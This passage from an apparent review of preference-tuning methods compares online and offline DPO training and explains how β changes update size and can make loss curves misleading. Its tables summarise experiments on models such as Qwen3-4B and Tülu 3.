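*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, isolated the effect of sampling. It trained 770-million-parameter models with the IPO loss, either on a fixed dataset or on pairs of responses that the model generated during training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement and labelled the fixed dataset. The offline models learned directly from those labels. The online models learned from a smaller preference model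 trained on the same labels, so they had no extra information about how the larger one ranked responses.

The researchers compared the models at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a method can otherwise look better only because it has moved further from that model. Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four tasks, though the difference was small on two. The researchers had tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs but only one setting for the online runs, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the online advantage.

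They then saved every pair that an online run had produced, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. This barely helped on three of the four tasks, even though the model was trained on exactly the same responses as in the online run. On the fourth, based on chat comparisons, it closed much of the gap between offline and online training. Only heavy shuffling did harm, which suggests that pairs are most useful when they resemble what the model writes at that point in training. Pairs written by the finished online model also gave poor results, although that model was much better than the SFT model. The gap persisted in larger models and with a loss closer to SFT.

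*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods across many datasets and tests, and also considered how the reward model and training prompts affect PPO. Such comparisons are weaker evidence about sampling, because PPO differs from DPO in its loss and its use of a reward model as well as in training on fresh responses. PPO also does not always outperform DPO, as the comparison in Tülu 3 showed.

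*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a counterexample that shows what fresh responses could add. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the first is preferred to the second in the data, and the third has zero probability under the reference model. A model that gives them probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90% minimises the DPO loss, because the loss only compares the first two. PPO would not produce this model, because its KL penalty rules out responses with zero probability under the reference model. Real reference models give every response some probability, so this is a limiting case and the problem is usually milder.

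Fresh responses have also helped larger models, in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) with 8 billion parameters and by Pang and colleagues with 70 billion.

### Whether fresh responses make the repairs unnecessary

Some variants are designed to fix failures that on-policy data might prevent. The squeezing effect, for example, is strongest when training lowers the probability of responses that the model would almost never write. If the rejected response is sampled from the model itself, lowering its probability is more likely to correct a mistake the model actually makes.

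Repeated sampling can also reveal which responses have gained the lost probability. In the example with three responses, a model that writes the third 90% of the time and the first 10% would produce both in 18% of its sampled pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A judge could mark the third as worse, and the next update would lower its probability. A fixed dataset never contains that comparison, whichever loss is used.

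The evidence against this argument is also substantial. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, on-policy pairs caused harmful displacement, but human-labelled pairs from other models caused none. Two samples from one model tend to resemble each other, which makes their probabilities more likely to fall together. However, the on-policy pairs were sampled before training, so the experiment did not test whether continual resampling would have corrected the damage.

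In the DeepMind experiments, the chosen responses in the original dataset became less likely under both online and offline training, though the fall was clearest offline. The online fall is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the online models were not training on those responses and may have shifted towards better ones. Online training also over-optimised, with win rates rising and then falling as the models moved away from the SFT model. The preference model that guided them became less accurate on the new responses.

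On-policy data are not always necessary. In delta learning's best dataset, models other than the one being trained wrote both responses in each pair. Sampling new responses from the model being trained can correct its drift towards text that nobody judged, but it doesn't help if the judge prefers the wrong text.

### β and the size of the updates

Researchers usually treat β as the setting that controls how far DPO may move a model from its reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that it also changes the size of each update. If Δ is the margin, the slope of the loss with respect to Δ is

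−β · σ(−βΔ).

At the start of training, Δ is zero, so the slope is −β/2. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the learning rate to get each update, so halving β halves the first update. Kruzhilov measured initial gradients over a 20-fold range of β and found them proportional to β to within about 2%.

β thus has two opposing effects. A lower value keeps pairs active until they reach a larger margin, but it also makes every step smaller. To combine the two effects, suppose that a pair stops mattering once the strength of its slope falls to some small threshold τ. Solving β · σ(−βΔ) = τ gives the margin at which training stalls:

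Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ.

When β is below 2τ, the initial updates are too weak to move the model far from its reference. Above 2τ, the margin rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ and then falls. Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, with SGD and a fixed learning rate.

| β | KL divergence from the reference (nats per token) | Mean margin (nats) |
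|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |

The usual rule that a lower β allows more movement holds only above the peak, which here lies near 0.003. The threshold τ depends on the learning rate, gradient noise and length of training, so the peak will be elsewhere in other experiments.

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, removes much of this effect. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a constant factor such as β cancels. This fails only when gradients are so small that a stabilising constant in the formula dominates. Kruzhilov estimates that this happens early in training when β is around 0.00001 or lower, far below the usual 0.01 to 0.2. The rise on the left of the peak therefore matters mainly with SGD or extremely small β.

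### Equal losses from different models

DPO's loss depends only on the product of β and the margin. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.31, although the model with the larger margin has moved twice as far on that pair. Loss curves from runs with different values of β therefore cannot show which model has changed more.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with two settings, again using SGD. The second had twice the β and half the learning rate of the first, so the margin initially grew at nearly the same rate in both. The table gives averages over four seeds at the end of training.

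| | β = 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | β = 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence (nats per token) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, strict, per prompt | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The losses were almost identical, but the first model had moved nearly three times as far and scored 14 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. In a similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3, the KL divergences differed about tenfold. On a noisier dialogue dataset, the loss curves stayed apart for much of training, though the KL divergences still differed by a factor of two to three. All these runs trained add-on matrices in models of at most 4 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size when larger models are fully trained.

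### How a new loss can win through its step size

Suppose a researcher divides DPO's loss by β and presents the result as a new variant. The two losses have the same minimum, but at β = 0.01 the new one has gradients 100 times as large. If both are trained using SGD with the same learning rate, and that rate is too low for DPO, the variant will do better only because it takes larger steps.

Kruzhilov proposes a version of this rescaled loss, with a constant subtracted so that it starts at zero, to make loss curves easier to compare, but does not claim that it improves on well-tuned DPO. With learning rates adjusted to give equal updates, the rescaled loss scored 49.4% and 63.4% on AlpacaEval 2 at the two settings above, against 48.6% and 62.4% for standard DPO. Changing β and the learning rate moved the score by 14 points, compared with about one point for rewriting the loss. On HelpSteer3,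 eight matched pairs of runs showed no significant difference between the losses, although eight are too few to rule out a small one.

The same problem arises with variants that do have a different optimum. At β = 0.1 and a margin of zero, the slope of IPO's squared loss is −10 and that of DPO's loss is −0.05, a 200-fold difference. Lowering β makes IPO's first updates larger and DPO's smaller. Under SGD, comparing the two at the same β and learning rate would therefore be unfair.

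AdamW cancels constant factors that multiply the whole loss, but this does not make all losses comparable. In a loss with two terms, β still sets their relative strength. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO pushes the chosen response's log-probability up with a strength of 0.05, and an NLL term averaged over 100 tokens adds 0.01. At β = 0.01, DPO's push is only 0.005, so the NLL term is stronger. Losses also differ in how quickly their updates fade once a pair is in the right order, which affects the best learning rate and length of training. The practical remedy is to tune each loss separately, with equally thorough searches.

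### Which effects share a scale

Score differences are comparable only when they come from the same model and test. The table lists experiments that meet this condition and varied both the loss and something else, including some from earlier sections.

| Source | Model and measure | Change with the loss held fixed | Effect (points) | Difference between losses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Tülu 3 8B, average of eleven tests | models that wrote the pairs | 4.1 | 1.0, DPO over SimPO |
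| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | stronger reward model for labelling, with DPO | 7.9 | 4.4 to 5.5, SimPO over DPO |
| Meng and colleagues | same, with better labels | SimPO's learning rate, 0.4 to 1.0 millionths | 14.9 | 5.5, SimPO over DPO |
| Lambert and colleagues | early Tülu 3 checkpoint, average of twelve tests | one pass over the data instead of three | 3.9 | 0.5, length-normalised DPO over DPO at three passes |
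| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-Chat, GSM8K | second round with new solutions | 4.9 | 11.3, NLL term over plain DPO |

In the first four rows, the other change had a larger effect than the change of loss. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO with the better labels scored 48.2% and SimPO with the original ones 44.7%, so better labels helped more than switching to SimPO. In the last row, however, adding the NLL term helped more than fresh solutions did, although plain DPO may have had less tuning.

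The rows cannot be ranked against one another. A gain of 11 points on one of eleven tests adds only 1 point to their average, so a small change in an average may reflect a large change in one skill. Even results on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Kruzhilov used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge AlpacaEval 2, while Meng and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, so the 14-point effect of β and learning rate in Kruzhilov's study and SimPO's 5.5-point lead in Meng and colleagues' study are on different scales.

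The size of an effect also depends on the range of settings tested. A comparison that includes a poor dataset or an unsuitable learning rate will make data or tuning look very important, just as SimPO's results at an extreme target margin made the choice of loss look important. Developers who already have good data and a sensible learning rate would gain less from improving them than these ranges suggest. The Tülu 3 results still give one reason to expect data to remain important in larger models. A fixed dataset becomes weaker relative to the model as the model improves, and replacing UltraFeedback helped more at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.
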